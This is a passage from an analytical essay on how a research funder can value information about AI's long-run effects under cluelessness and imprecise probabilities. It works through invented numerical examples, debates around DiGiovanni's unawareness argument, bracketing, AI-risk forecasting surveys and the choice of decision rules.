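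### Could learning lead to a worse choice?

Even private study might do harm, not just a large research programme. DiGiovanni imagines someone who spends their free time thinking about which interventions would hold up despite unawareness, instead of reflecting on virtue ethics. This might change which strategies they think of later, and they might attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it takes for granted that the person will choose well later. DiGiovanni thinks we can't assume that our future selves will be perfectly coherent extensions of our present ones.

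He also has an argument that doesn't assume the future self will make a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that if a funder stops thinking now, it will later back a project with an expected value between −100 and 300, depending on which probability function in its set is used. If it thinks for longer, it will find and back a project worth 10 under every function. The first project has the higher expected value under some functions, so under maximality the funder has no reason to keep thinking, even if thinking is free and has no side effects.

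Bradley and Steele's committee has the same problem, because the member who values the first project at 300 doesn't want a process that will lead the group to drop it. DiGiovanni admits that the example is oversimplified and that some other principle might justify further thought. Still, the example shows that even if s were zero, research would not always be required.

### How often have new considerations reversed a verdict?

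Part of DiGiovanni's evidence for the third premise is historical. If people who try to improve the world keep discovering considerations that turn good plans into bad ones, they should expect more such discoveries. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a participant, Ben West, challenged this argument by asking for the clearest example of such a discovery. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to eat less beef. People who give up beef may eat chicken or fish instead, and it takes many more of these animals to produce the same amount of meat.

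West replied that people had been discussing this problem since at least 2007. They had also long discussed the danger that warnings about powerful AI would attract people to build it. Campaigners knew of these risks, though they may have misjudged them. In West's experience, the past decade has mostly brought better evidence about familiar ideas, and few new ideas. DiGiovanni answered that people had known of the risks only in broad terms, without seeing the specific ways they could come about.

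Another participant thought effective altruism was too young a movement to be a good example, and suggested gunpowder instead. Alchemists developed it while looking for a way to live forever, and could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. Gunpowder is a better example for a research funder because the side effect came from the research itself and was far larger than the intended benefit.

If, as West observes, a decade of searching has produced few reversals, the unknown side effects may be smaller than DiGiovanni fears. But the same record weakens the case for funding more searching of this kind, because it suggests that the results will seldom change a decision, unless, as West allows, the past searching was poor or the big surprise is still to come.

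### The critique from learning

Kirdan (2026), in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, accepts imprecise probabilities but finds DiGiovanni's conclusion hard to believe when applied to learning. If we could in principle stop being clueless about some class of strategies, it would be strange for steps towards doing so to be no better justified than acting at random. The conclusion also conflicts with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying alive, learning and gathering resources.

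Kirdan acknowledges that free evidence can widen a range of probabilities, that some people with imprecise beliefs may pay to avoid it, and that real knowledge is never free, but argues that none of this is peculiar to impartial altruism. Someone studying for any purpose may learn something misleading or change slightly as a person, yet in most fields we can find some mixture of study, food and rest that is better than doing only one of them forever. Kirdan asks what makes the impartial case so different that we can't even tell whether it is better to stay alive and learn.

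DiGiovanni thinks the difference is one of degree and depends on how many of an action's effects count. For a student who wants to pass an exam, the effects of studying on the rest of the world are irrelevant, so s is close to zero. For an impartial altruist, those effects count in full and may be much larger than the benefit of knowing more. In the EA Forum discussion thread, DiGiovanni says he probably wouldn't be clueless if he were trapped in a box where his actions had tightly limited effects, but he can't think of a real case like that.

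He does grant much of what Kirdan's conditional supposes. In the question-and-answer session, he says that some amount of information and theory would in principle end our cluelessness, even if we couldn't observe the far future. But he doesn't think it would be enough for AI to make forecasts over several years much better calibrated, and he suspects that even a theory of political movements as good as twentieth-century economics would fall short. So he and Kirdan can agree that it may be possible to end our cluelessness and still disagree about whether we have reason to try.

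### A model of exploring

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tries to show that setting out can be justified without a precise probability. The poster discloses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's AI models, wrote the whole essay and its simulations, and says they reproduced the results themselves.

One simulation has ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. An agent that tries a project learns something about that project's value. Over 500 rounds, an agent with precise beliefs gained about 661 on average. An agent with imprecise beliefs that chose at random among the permitted options did as well, gaining about 670. Another agent with the same imprecise beliefs took the safe option unless a project was better than 0 even in the worst case. It never tried a project in any of the 300 runs, so it learned nothing and its ranges never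 narrowed. In a different simulation, with a single choice and no feedback, an arbitrary best guess did no better than a coin toss.

A simpler model compares staying in a familiar field with exploring an unfamiliar one. The familiar field yields 1 per round for T rounds. With probability r, the unfamiliar field yields 2 per round. Otherwise the explorer suffers a one-time harm of 50, loses a round and goes home. Exploring therefore yields 2T or T − 51, and it has the higher expected value when:

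r > 51 / (T + 51)

This threshold is about 0.34 for 100 rounds and 0.09 for 500. Someone who knows only that r lies between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if 500 rounds remain, because exploring is better at every r in that range. Maximality requires exploring here, just as it requires the funder to buy cheap information.

DiGiovanni replies that he never recommended inaction, which he considers incomparable with the other options too. He also objects that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine whether an action is good or bad overall, and that nobody knows T. In the model at r = 0.15, exploring is better only if T is above 289, so someone who can say only that T lies between 100 and 500 cannot tell whether exploring is better. Uncertainty about the harm has a similar effect. Even with 500 rounds, exploring is no longer better at every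 point in the range if the harm could exceed about 87.

The essay anticipates part of this by noting that the benefits over a long enough horizon outweigh any finite harm. In the comments, dan.pandori accepts that DiGiovanni doesn't recommend inaction and says the remaining disagreement is empirical, about how quickly learning reduces cluelessness. That seems right. The model shows that imprecision alone doesn't make learning unjustified, but it assumes that one visit reveals everything relevant about the new field. A funder can't expect a study of AI's long-run effects to reveal that much.

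A funder has a stronger case for using research that already exists, because reading the report doesn't change any side effects the research has already had. If perfect information about the programme is already available, then at every p from 0.4 to 0.7, following it is better than funding blindly or holding back. DiGiovanni similarly granted a commenter, for the sake of argument, that researching a question and acting on the result beats researching it and giving no recommendation. He added that this doesn't settle whether to do the research in the first place.

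### Saving money and keeping research private

One response to large side effects is to choose activities that have few of them. DiGiovanni calls these activities low-footprint capacity-building. His examples are saving money, making contact with selected people who share one's priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. Building a movement or trying to influence how companies develop AI has a high footprint. The argument for a low footprint is that a successor with more knowledge and money will choose better, provided little else changes in the meantime.

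If keeping the findings private reduces s from 40 to 10 in the running example, buying goes from optional to required. A funder persuaded by this would favour internal analysts and reserves over public reports, at least where publication could do serious harm.

DiGiovanni thinks that even saving money has side effects that could be good or bad overall. For example, other funders may follow your example and save money that would have paid for a valuable project with a deadline. His main objection is that any concrete way of building capacity may have large effects on events that determine the long-term future, such as which values control advanced AI, and that these effects could easily outweigh the intended one.

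Keeping the research private also can't remove the side effects of how the funder uses the information. Suppose the research itself has no side effects, but the programme has additional effects worth anything from −t to +t, and the research reveals nothing about them. If t is below 100, the funder should still fund the programme after good news and hold back after bad news. The price below which both rules require it to buy perfect information falls from 30 to 0.3 × (100 − t), which is 15 at t = 50 and 0 at t = 100. If t is above 100, learning that the programme helps is no longer enough to settle whether to fund it.

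Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, defends capacity-building in an exchange with DiGiovanni. Vinding argues that unawareness counts in favour of capacity-building, because much of its value lies in being able to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. Vinding admits that large unintended effects are very plausible, but thinks they weaken the justification without removing it. A funder could also compare the best-supported strategy with one that looks clearly bad, since that difference should be easier to see.

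This reply needs a graded rule, because under maximality the unintended effects can make two strategies incomparable even if they only weaken the case for one of them. DiGiovanni doubts a graded rule would help, because he sees no reason to think the good end of the range is further from zero than the bad end. Vinding thinks the arguments for capacity-building are stronger than those against it, but concedes that the point about unforeseen considerations needs more development. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the competition's judges saw some promise in the winning essays, including Vinding's, but did not significantly change their minds.

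### Do unknown effects cancel out?

A simpler reply is that we should ignore effects we know nothing about. We have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so their expected value is zero. If this is right, s drops out of the example and the funder should buy perfect information at any price below 30, as before.

The reply works for effects that are symmetrical. The analyst's journey to work will change the timing of many later events, but we have no more reason to expect a disaster from it than from staying at home. The reply works less well when there are specific reasons to expect both benefit and harm. Hiring a safety researcher to study a programme may take them away from better work, or keep them from joining a company that is racing to develop AI. Nothing guarantees that these possibilities balance exactly.

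DiGiovanni also rejects symmetry for effects that nobody has thought of. Suppose campaigners for the welfare of digital minds discover that their work could help misaligned AI gain public sympathy. This should affect their view of what else they may have missed, but it's unclear how much. It's also unclear how well the ideas they have noticed represent the rest, since people tend to notice ideas that interest them.

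A commenter on *Cluelessness* answered that if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni argues that the discoveries give us reasons in both directions but no way to weigh them.

In the question-and-answer session, a participant posting on behalf of the AI model Claude compared the unknown effects to Joyce's urn of paired coins, where a credence of exactly 1/2 is right, and asked why we shouldn't treat unknown effects the same way unless we have a reason not to. DiGiovanni replied that we can have reasons to doubt that a set of possibilities is symmetric without being able to name any of them. The participant then asked whether such general reasons justify only a limited range of side effects. The exchange ends without an answer, though the funder needs one. A general suspicion of bias might justify an s of 10, at which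 the research would still be required, but it is much harder to see how it could justify an s of 1,000.

Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, reaches a similar conclusion to the symmetry reply on pragmatic grounds, by favoring simple and robust arguments. "Knowing more will help us choose" is about as simple as an argument for research can be. DiGiovanni accepts that an argument with fewer steps has fewer places to go wrong, but he denies that this makes the sum of all the more complicated effects small. Crisford's heuristic needs their sum to be small if it is meant to track total consequences.

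### Setting aside the effects we are clueless about

Bracketing, a different proposal developed by Jesse Clifton and others, holds that effects we can't weigh give us no reason for or against an action, so we should decide based on the remaining effects. It doesn't assume that the unknown effects add up to zero.

Whether bracketing supports research depends on what the funder brackets. If it sets aside only the side effects, it should buy perfect information at a price of 5. If it is also clueless about the programme's effects on the far future, it may set those aside too. That removes the benefit of the information and leaves only the certain cost of 5, so the funder should not buy. Bracketing could therefore justify funding research on AI futures, or justify moving all of that funding to work with near-term benefits.

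DiGiovanni objects that the effects can be divided up in many ways, with no clear reason to prefer one. Bracketing's defenders therefore look for a natural unit, such as a person or a region of space and time. Aldred and Tremlett describe two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we judge what is better for each individual and then add up the clear verdicts. In top-down bracketing, we judge what is better for each possible group and follow the verdict for the largest group that has a clear one.

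Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree about research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study is certain to lower Ann's welfare by 1. It changes Bob's welfare by x and Cleo's by 10 − x, where x could be anything from −50 to 50. Ann is the only individual for whom the study is clearly better or worse, so bottom-up bracketing implies that it shouldn't be done. But the three together gain 9 whatever x is, so top-down bracketing implies that it should.

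A commenter on DiGiovanni's work tested the idea on a sniper who has a terrorist in view from four miles away. The terrorist is holding a child, and nobody can tell which of them the bullet is more likely to hit. Firing would also hurt the sniper's shoulder. Bracketing out the effects on the terrorist and the child leaves the shoulder pain as a reason not to fire. The commenter first found this convincing but later mostly lost the intuition, because setting aside only the child or only the terrorist seemed no more arbitrary than setting aside both. In the funder's case, the research bill of 5 corresponds to the shoulder pain.

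DiGiovanni, one of the judges, said an essay defending the bottom-up version had moved him towards it. He remains pessimistic that the best-motivated versions will guide action, since an ordinary donation may be good for some far-future people and bad for others. Mogensen raised a related doubt about how to identify the same person across different possible futures. Until these questions are settled, a funder that brackets should at least say which effects it has set aside, because that choice can determine how the whole budget is spent.

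### Who has to worry about this?

The unawareness argument applies to people who try to compare actions by their total consequences. If they accept all three premises and the maximality-like standard behind them, they are permitted to fund research, but they can't claim that doing so is better than not. If they reject the second premise and act on best guesses, they can go back to the standard formulas. They should then include every side effect they can think of, however speculative, and research into overlooked considerations could be worth a great deal to them.

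DiGiovanni thinks people can still have reasons to prefer one action to another when impartial consequences don't favor either. In the discussion thread, a commenter asked him to compare killing the hundred people best placed to reduce uncertainty about the value of different actions with giving them $10 million that would otherwise have paid for torture. He denied that impartial consequences justify preferring the grant, but warned that this is a separate question from what to do all things considered. Rules against killing and concern for the people in front of us still apply. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), also by DiGiovanni, discusses how to act on such norms when impartial ones don't settle what to do. He thinks the boundary between impartial and other reasons is less arbitrary than any boundary between kinds of consequences.

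Those other reasons may support research. A board may have promised its donors to investigate before it spends, or a public body may have a legal duty to investigate. People whose aims are limited in time or space can also compare consequences directly, because most of the side effects fall outside those aims. Suppose the research's side effects range from −10 to +10 within a government's own country over the next decade, and from −100 to +100 if everything counts. If the programme's whole benefit also falls within that country and decade, s is 10 for the government, and both rules require it to buy the research.

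But narrowing the aim can also shrink the benefit. If the government makes the side effects manageable by considering only a tenth of the programme's effects, the programme's stakes are +10 and −10, and both rules require the government to buy perfect information only if the price is below 3. At a price of 5, they no longer require the purchase, even if it has no side effects.

Some funders are already spending money on the question. Tremlett's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) says the contest's arguments could influence the priorities of a funder called Macroscopic, though the bar is high, and that it might pay strong entrants to do further research on cluelessness. DiGiovanni proposes testing which forecasting methods work best in fields where new considerations have often overturned old conclusions. By his own argument, he can't show that doing such research is better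 for the world overall than not doing it. When someone asked in the discussion thread whether he had ever taken an action he could justify on those grounds, he said he didn't think so.

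## How could a funder set a research budget with these results?

A funder that can put limits on a study's side effects can use the earlier thresholds to sort proposals into those it should fund, those it should reject, and those the evidence leaves open. The results below for the running example are again calculated from invented figures.

### A procedure for one proposal

1. Name the decision that the research would inform, list the options, and write down what the funder would do after each possible finding.

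2. State the credal set. For each end of it, find someone who would defend that probability, and record their argument.

3. Calculate the value of the research under each probability in the set, including probabilities well inside it.

4. Compare these values with the full cost, including staff time, delay and the worst side effects that the funder takes seriously.

If the research costs less than every value, the funder should buy it. If it costs more than every value, E-admissibility rules it out, although maximality may still permit it. If the cost falls between the lowest and highest values, the choice is open.

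Suppose a funder has proposals about three separate programmes, each with its own p between 0.4 and 0.7:

| Proposal | Cost | Range of values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, programme 1 | 20 | 30 to 50 | Buy |
| 80% study, programme 2 | 15 | 10 to 30 | Open |
| 60% study, programme 3 | 25 | 0 to 10 | Reject |

The research budget should be from 20 to 35. To get a single figure, the funder has to decide on the proposal in the middle row.

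Each step can go wrong when the subject is AI. Naming the decision is hard because people often commission AI forecasts before they know what the options will be. Without options, the findings can't change a decision, so the formulas give no value. But one study may inform several decisions. If three programmes have the same unknown p, one 80% study is worth 30 to 90 for all three. If the study costs 25, it is in the open zone when the funder uses the finding for one programme, but it is worth buying when the funder will use the finding for all three.

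The ends of the credal set are usually open to argument, and they can decide the result. If the upper end of the range for p moves from 0.7 to 0.8, the lowest value of the 80% study falls from 10 to 0. Anyone who defends 0.7 must therefore explain why 0.8 is unreasonable. Iskandar wants the set to contain every defensible probability function and leave out implausible ones. He also wants the analyst to fix the decision rule before seeing any results. It makes sense to fix the ends in advance too, since an analyst who knows what result each end gives can easily choose the one that gives the preferred answer.

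The funder also has to estimate the study's accuracy. Nobody has a long record of comparing studies of AI's long-run effects with what happened, so this estimate may also be a range. If the accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the study's value ranges from 0 to 40 instead of 10 to 30.

When many inputs are uncertain, the analyst can't check every combination. Iskandar recommends a coarse search of the set, followed by a finer one near the highest and lowest values. This can show which disagreements are unimportant. In the chemotherapy model, nobody knew how strongly the treatment's benefits and harms were correlated. Varying the correlation from −0.4 to 0.4 only moved the value of learning the treatment's effect from about £326 to £333 per patient, so there would be little point in arguing about it. Under the reference analysis, learning the treatment's effect alone was worth nearly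 as much as learning everything. An AI funder that found one input this important could commission a study of it and leave the rest uncertain.

The cost is the easiest figure to understate. A proposal lists salaries and computing, but leaves out the value a grant loses while the board waits and the side effects discussed in the previous section.

### Compare differences, not ranges

A funder often has to choose between projects whose values are both ranges. Suppose the 80% study costs 12 and perfect information about the same programme costs 27. After costs, the study is worth −2 to 18 and perfect information is worth 3 to 23. The funder may still be able to rank the two, even though these ranges overlap.

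A funder can choose perfect information over the study even though the ranges of their values overlap. Perfect information is worth exactly 20 more than the study at every p from 0.4 to 0.7 and costs 15 more, so its net value is 5 higher at every p in the credal set. The ranges overlap only because they compare perfect information at p = 0.7 with the study at p = 0.5, and p can't have both values at once.

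Comparing ranges can also suggest a ranking that the members don't share. Suppose that a lenient study always approves a programme that would help, but also approves 40% of those that would backfire. A strict study never approves a programme that would backfire, but rejects 40% of those that would help. Their values are:

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
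| Lenient study | 16 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 16 to 30 |
| Strict study | 24 | 30 | 16 | 2 | 2 to 30 |

If the two studies cost the same, maximality permits buying either one. The lenient study's range has the same top as the strict study's and a higher bottom, but the strict study is worth 8 more for a member with p = 0.4.

The difference in value between two projects is most useful when they share their main uncertainty. Suppose that publishing either the 80% study or the perfect information would draw the same attention to the programme, with an effect anywhere from −50 to +50. This makes both projects optional compared with doing no research. The shared effect cancels when the funder compares the two projects, so perfect information is still better by 5. The funder can therefore know which project it would choose even if it doesn't know whether to do either.

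Projects about unrelated questions are harder to rank because their probabilities can vary independently. Perfect information about one programme could be worth 20 more or 20 less than perfect information about another, so the cheaper project is better for every member only if it costs at least 20 less. Different stakes can make the ranking clear. If the second programme's outcomes are twice as large, information about it is worth 60 to 100, so it is the better purchase whenever it costs less than 10 more.

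### Published estimates for AI risk

There are few actual estimates of what information about AI risk is worth. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) published some of the first in *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, such as whether AI systems will be stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030.

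After a quick screening round, eight superforecasters and 11 experts estimated how likely some of these events were and how much each would change their estimate of the extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues then measured how much uncertainty each question would remove. Let u be someone's probability of extinction and c their probability of the event. Let u₁ be their probability of extinction if the event happens, and u₀ if it doesn't. The measure is:

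Expected reduction in uncertainty = H(u) − c H(u₁) − (1 − c) H(u₀)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the outcome is certain and highest at a probability of 1/2. For a probability x, H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). Dividing the reduction by H(u) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that answering the question removes on average.

One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would restrict people's lives in this way by 2030. If it happened, the forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The formula gives a share of about 25%, the figure McCaslin and colleagues report.

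Now suppose the person is unsure of the 0.5%, and c could be anything from 0.1% to 1%, while the other two probabilities stay the same. c can't be higher than 1%, because the event alone would then contribute more than 0.1% to the extinction risk. To calculate a decision value, we also need a decision, such as whether to take a precaution that costs 1,000 and is worth 100,000 if AI would otherwise cause extinction. With these invented amounts, the precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1%.

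| Probability of the event | Share of uncertainty removed | Value for the precaution decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 25% | 45 |
| 1% | 59% | 90 |

Changing c by less than one percentage point multiplies both results about tenfold. This is a serious problem for AI questions, because few people can say whether they think an unprecedented event has a 0.1% or a 1% chance.

A question can also reduce uncertainty without affecting the decision. If the precaution cost 20,000, it would be worth taking only at a risk above 20%. The question would still remove 25% of this forecaster's uncertainty at c = 0.5%, but it would be worth nothing for the decision, because even the bad answer raises the risk to only 10%. The published scores can therefore help a funder choose topics, but not decide how much to pay.

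An analyst should do the calculation for each person before summarising the results, as McCaslin and colleagues did, because the group averages can mislead. On average, the experts put the extinction risk at 16.8% and the chance of these restrictions at 37%, and thought the restrictions would make extinction 1.9 times as likely. Putting these averages into the formula gives a share of about 10%, but the average of the shares calculated from each expert's answers was only 1.26%. The superforecasters' averages are inconsistent with each other. They gave the event a 16% chance and said it would multiply the risk by 13.4, which would make the overall risk at least twice what they said it was. A single extreme answer explains most of this inconsistency.

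A spread of forecasts isn't automatically a credal set, as the ten-forecaster example showed. But if a funder could find no fault in any of these forecasters' reasoning and put them all in its set, the lowest value of every question would be close to zero, because for every question at least one respondent learned little or nothing from the answer. No question would then be worth even a modest price under every member of the set.

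The rankings of the questions are uncertain too, because no difference between their average scores was statistically significant. The evidence for the interview method as a whole is better. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure but takes it from market prices instead of asking people how they would change their minds. Eight AI models proposed smaller questions that might help answer 293 larger ones from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. An answer counts as informative if the market price of the larger question moves between the day before the answer arrives and the day after. Prices also move for other reasons, and even the strongest models only narrowly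 beat a baseline with random timing.

This method uses actual price changes instead of guesses about future beliefs, but it needs an active market and a single price for each question. Extinction by 2100 suits such a market poorly because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it would happen. Dai and colleagues also note that different measures of information can rank the same questions differently, which is another reason for a funder to start from the decision it has to make.

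### Findings with an agreed meaning

In the forecasting surveys, experts and superforecasters interpreted one possible outcome in opposite ways. The question asked whether there would still be no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, meaning no AI system that is broadly capable and also shows good signs of doing what people want. If this happened, the experts would on average raise their estimates of the chance of extinction to 1.5 times their previous level, while the superforecasters would lower theirs to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the outcome as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind.

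Disagreement about what a study's result means can make the range of values misleading. Suppose one analyst thinks a study of the programme is right 80% of the time, and another thinks its method is so biased that it is right only 20% of the time. The funder keeps both views in its set without mixing them. For any p from 0.4 to 0.7, each analyst values the study at 10 to 30, since even the second can use it by doing the opposite of what it recommends. Both would buy it at a price of 5, although they would act on its result in opposite ways.

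The two analysts would then disagree about what to do with the study's result. Following the study would gain as much as 30 if the first analyst is right, but could lose 50 compared with the best choice without the study if the second is right. Doing the opposite has the same problem in reverse. No single plan captures the gain of 10 to 30 that both analysts expect.

This is why the first step of the procedure includes a single plan for responding to each possible finding. The analyst should calculate how much the plan gains over the best option available without the study, under each probability function. If the gain exceeds the study's cost under every function, the members agree on buying the study and on how to use it.

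The finding must also be strong enough to settle the choice for every member. Either finding from the 80% study does this when p lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A test of whether a monitoring tool catches faults that researchers have planted might also settle the choice, if everyone agrees that a tool that misses most of them won't help. A general forecast of AI progress is less likely to settle it, because faster progress could be good or bad news for the programme.

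Repeating a weak study can guarantee some value when a single study would not. Suppose p lies between 0.55 and 0.85. One 80% study has a lowest value of 0, because a funder who puts p at 0.85 would go ahead even after an unfavourable finding. Two such studies with independent errors have a lowest value of 6.2, because two unfavourable findings lower a probability of 0.85 to about 0.26, which is low enough to change the decision. But errors are often not independent. If both studies rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second may repeat the first one's error.

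### Should the funder diversify its sources?

Philosophers have found that two different sources can be no better than one source used twice, even when probabilities are precise. In these cases, the variety-of-evidence thesis, the claim that different sources are better, fails. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that it can fail whatever the chance that the sources are unreliable.

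Repeated results also provide evidence about their source. An article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes a common way to model this, in which a report depends on both whether the hypothesis is true and whether the instrument is reliable. Consistent reports then raise confidence in the instrument as well as in the hypothesis.

In an invented example, each research team has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. An unreliable team gives a favourable report 20% of the time, whatever the truth. The funder can commission two reports from one team or one report each from two independent teams.

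If p, the probability that the programme helps, starts at 0.5 and both reports are favourable, it rises to about 0.88 if the reports come from one team but only 0.84 if they come from two. An unreliable team would rarely give two favourable reports, so a team that does is probably reliable.

But the funder has to pay before it knows what the reports will say, and they may conflict. If one team contradicts itself, the funder learns that the team is unreliable and ignores it. If two teams disagree, the favourable report still counts for something, because unreliable teams rarely produce one. Over all possible results, the values are:

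| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team, two reports | 7.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two teams, one report each | 6.0 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 0 |

A member with p = 0.4 would prefer one team, and members with p = 0.5 or 0.6 would prefer two. The choice that gives the strongest confirmation after good news doesn't always have the higher value beforehand.

Ranges of probabilities add another complication. Varied evidence may strengthen confirmation and reduce uncertainty, which are natural to treat as one benefit when using a single probability but become two different claims when using a credal set (a set of probability distributions). *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) shows that both claims can fail, for different reasons and under different conditions, and that nobody could predict the failures without doing the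 formal analysis.

Suppose the funder in the team example knows only that an unreliable team gives favourable reports between 20% and 50% of the time. Starting from p = 0.5, two favourable reports from one team give a range of about 0.67 to 0.88, while one from each of two teams gives about 0.69 to 0.84. Using two teams narrows the range by raising the lower end and lowering the upper end, so whether it confirms the hypothesis more depends on which end we compare. Both ranges are entirely above 0.5, so the funder would make the same choice in either case.

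Despite these failures, diversifying by default is still reasonable, especially when the main worry is a mistake that one team would make every time. In *Variety of Evidence*, Landes (2018) found that a version of the thesis holds in many models, and concluded that the intuitive case for it emerges stronger. But a second team often costs more than a second report from the first, and a funder shouldn't assume the extra cost is worthwhile without trying a calculation like this one.

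### When the cost is in the open zone

Suppose that perfect information about the programme costs 45 and p lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Neither maximality nor E-admissibility settles whether the funder should buy the information in this case.

A cheaper study may let the funder avoid the difficult choice without adopting a new attitude to ambiguity. If the 80% study costs 5, it is better than perfect information by 20 at every p, because it costs 40 less and is worth only 20 less. It is also better than acting with no research. After the study's findings, perfect information would be worth at most about 37, so no member would pay 45 for it.

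This solution assumes that everyone agrees about the cheap study's accuracy and that delay does little harm. If waiting reduced the benefit of a successful programme from 100 to 90, a member at p = 0.7 would do slightly better by funding the programme immediately. The solution also assumes that evidence will tend to narrow the range. According to BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, the probabilities in a set often converge as evidence accumulates. Two favourable findings from independent 80% studies would narrow the range from 0.4–0.7 to about 0.91–0.97. But one favourable and one unfavourable finding would leave it at 0.4–0.7, and findings like the sharing report would widen it.

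Very quick screening can also mislead. In the forecasting project, colleagues standing in for the experts selected questions by quick judgement. As a check, the researchers included a few questions from the bottom half of the ranking, and the experts rated one of these second among the questions for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that the screening round only weakly predicted the main survey's results.

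If there is no good cheap study, the funder can adopt a rule that gives a single maximum price. Under the worst-case rule, it would pay at most 40, so at 45 it holds back. This assumes that the lowest expected value matters more than anything the funder might gain elsewhere in the range, and that holding back is safe. Under minimax regret, it would pay up to 50, so it buys the study at 45. This assumes that the funder most wants to avoid falling far short of the best available option. Adding another option may change the decision under this rule.

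The funder can also choose on the basis of other values. For example, a project might train researchers or fulfil a promise to donors to investigate before spending. If every member agrees that such a benefit is worth 16 in the same units, the effective price falls from 45 to 29 and both rules require the purchase. If nobody can put a number on the benefit, the funder can still use it to choose among the permitted options. The funder would then be assuming that it may use this value to decide when expected value doesn't settle the choice. A board should state that assumption openly, because it could otherwise use the same freedom to favour projects it already likes.

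Finally, the funder can use a single best guess for p. At p = 0.5, perfect information is worth 50 and the funder buys it, but at p = 0.65 it is worth 35 and the funder refuses. The funder must therefore trust its guess to within a few percentage points, which is hard to justify if it adopted a range because the evidence couldn't support a single number. Using the same guess for related decisions does make them consistent, whereas applying maximality to one purchase at a time doesn't.

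A funder could sensibly look for a cheaper study first, then count any other benefits that everyone accepts, and only then use a rule or a best guess. The first two steps rely on comparisons that every member shares, but the last requires the funder to add something the evidence doesn't supply. The funder should write down whichever rule it adopts before it sees the proposals, and apply it to the whole year's budget.

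### Is it worth studying the decision rule itself?

If the answer depends on the rule, a funder might pay philosophers and economists to work out which rule is right. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, asks when such research is valuable. Like other research, it is valuable only if some possible finding would change the choice. Learning that a pessimistic theory is correct, for example, might make every option look worse without changing which one is best.

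To calculate a value, we have to compare scores from different rules. Harris proposes that all reasonable theories agree about the value of guaranteed outcomes and disagree only about risky ones. A guaranteed gain of 10 is then worth 10 under every theory, which provides a common scale. The worst-case rule and the rule that weights the best and worst cases equally both fit this proposal. Minimax regret doesn't fit it easily, because an option's regret depends on which other options are available.

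Suppose the funder thinks the worst-case rule and the equal-weights rule are each 50% likely to be right, and perfect information costs 42. With p from 0.4 to 0.7, buying the information scores −2 under the worst-case rule and 13 under equal weights, an average of 5.5. Holding back scores 0 under both rules, and funding without the information averages −5, so the funder buys the information.

If the funder learned which rule was right, it would not buy under the worst-case rule and would buy under equal weights, for an average of 6.5. Learning the right rule is worth only 1 here. At a price of 35, it would be worth nothing, because the funder would buy under either rule.

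Research into which decision rule is right is worth more when the probability range is wide. With p from 0.1 to 0.9 and a price of 30, buying scores −20 under the worst-case rule and 20 under equal weights. The average is 0, the same as for not buying. If the funder learned which rule was right, it would buy only if that rule was equal weights, and the average would rise to 10. One answer could also guide many grants, so a large funder facing many deeply uncertain decisions might get good value from this research, if it could produce an answer.

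That last condition is hard to meet, since experts have argued about these rules for decades without agreeing. The calculation also gives each rule a precise probability of 50%, which someone who doubts precise probabilities about AI might reject too. And the funder needs a rule to decide whether to pay for research on rules, which could lead to an endless regress. Harris answers that every decision is forced, in the sense that we must either act now or keep deliberating, and that when forced we should do our best. A funder with a grant deadline can therefore pay for some work on decision rules while using its current rule for this year's budget.
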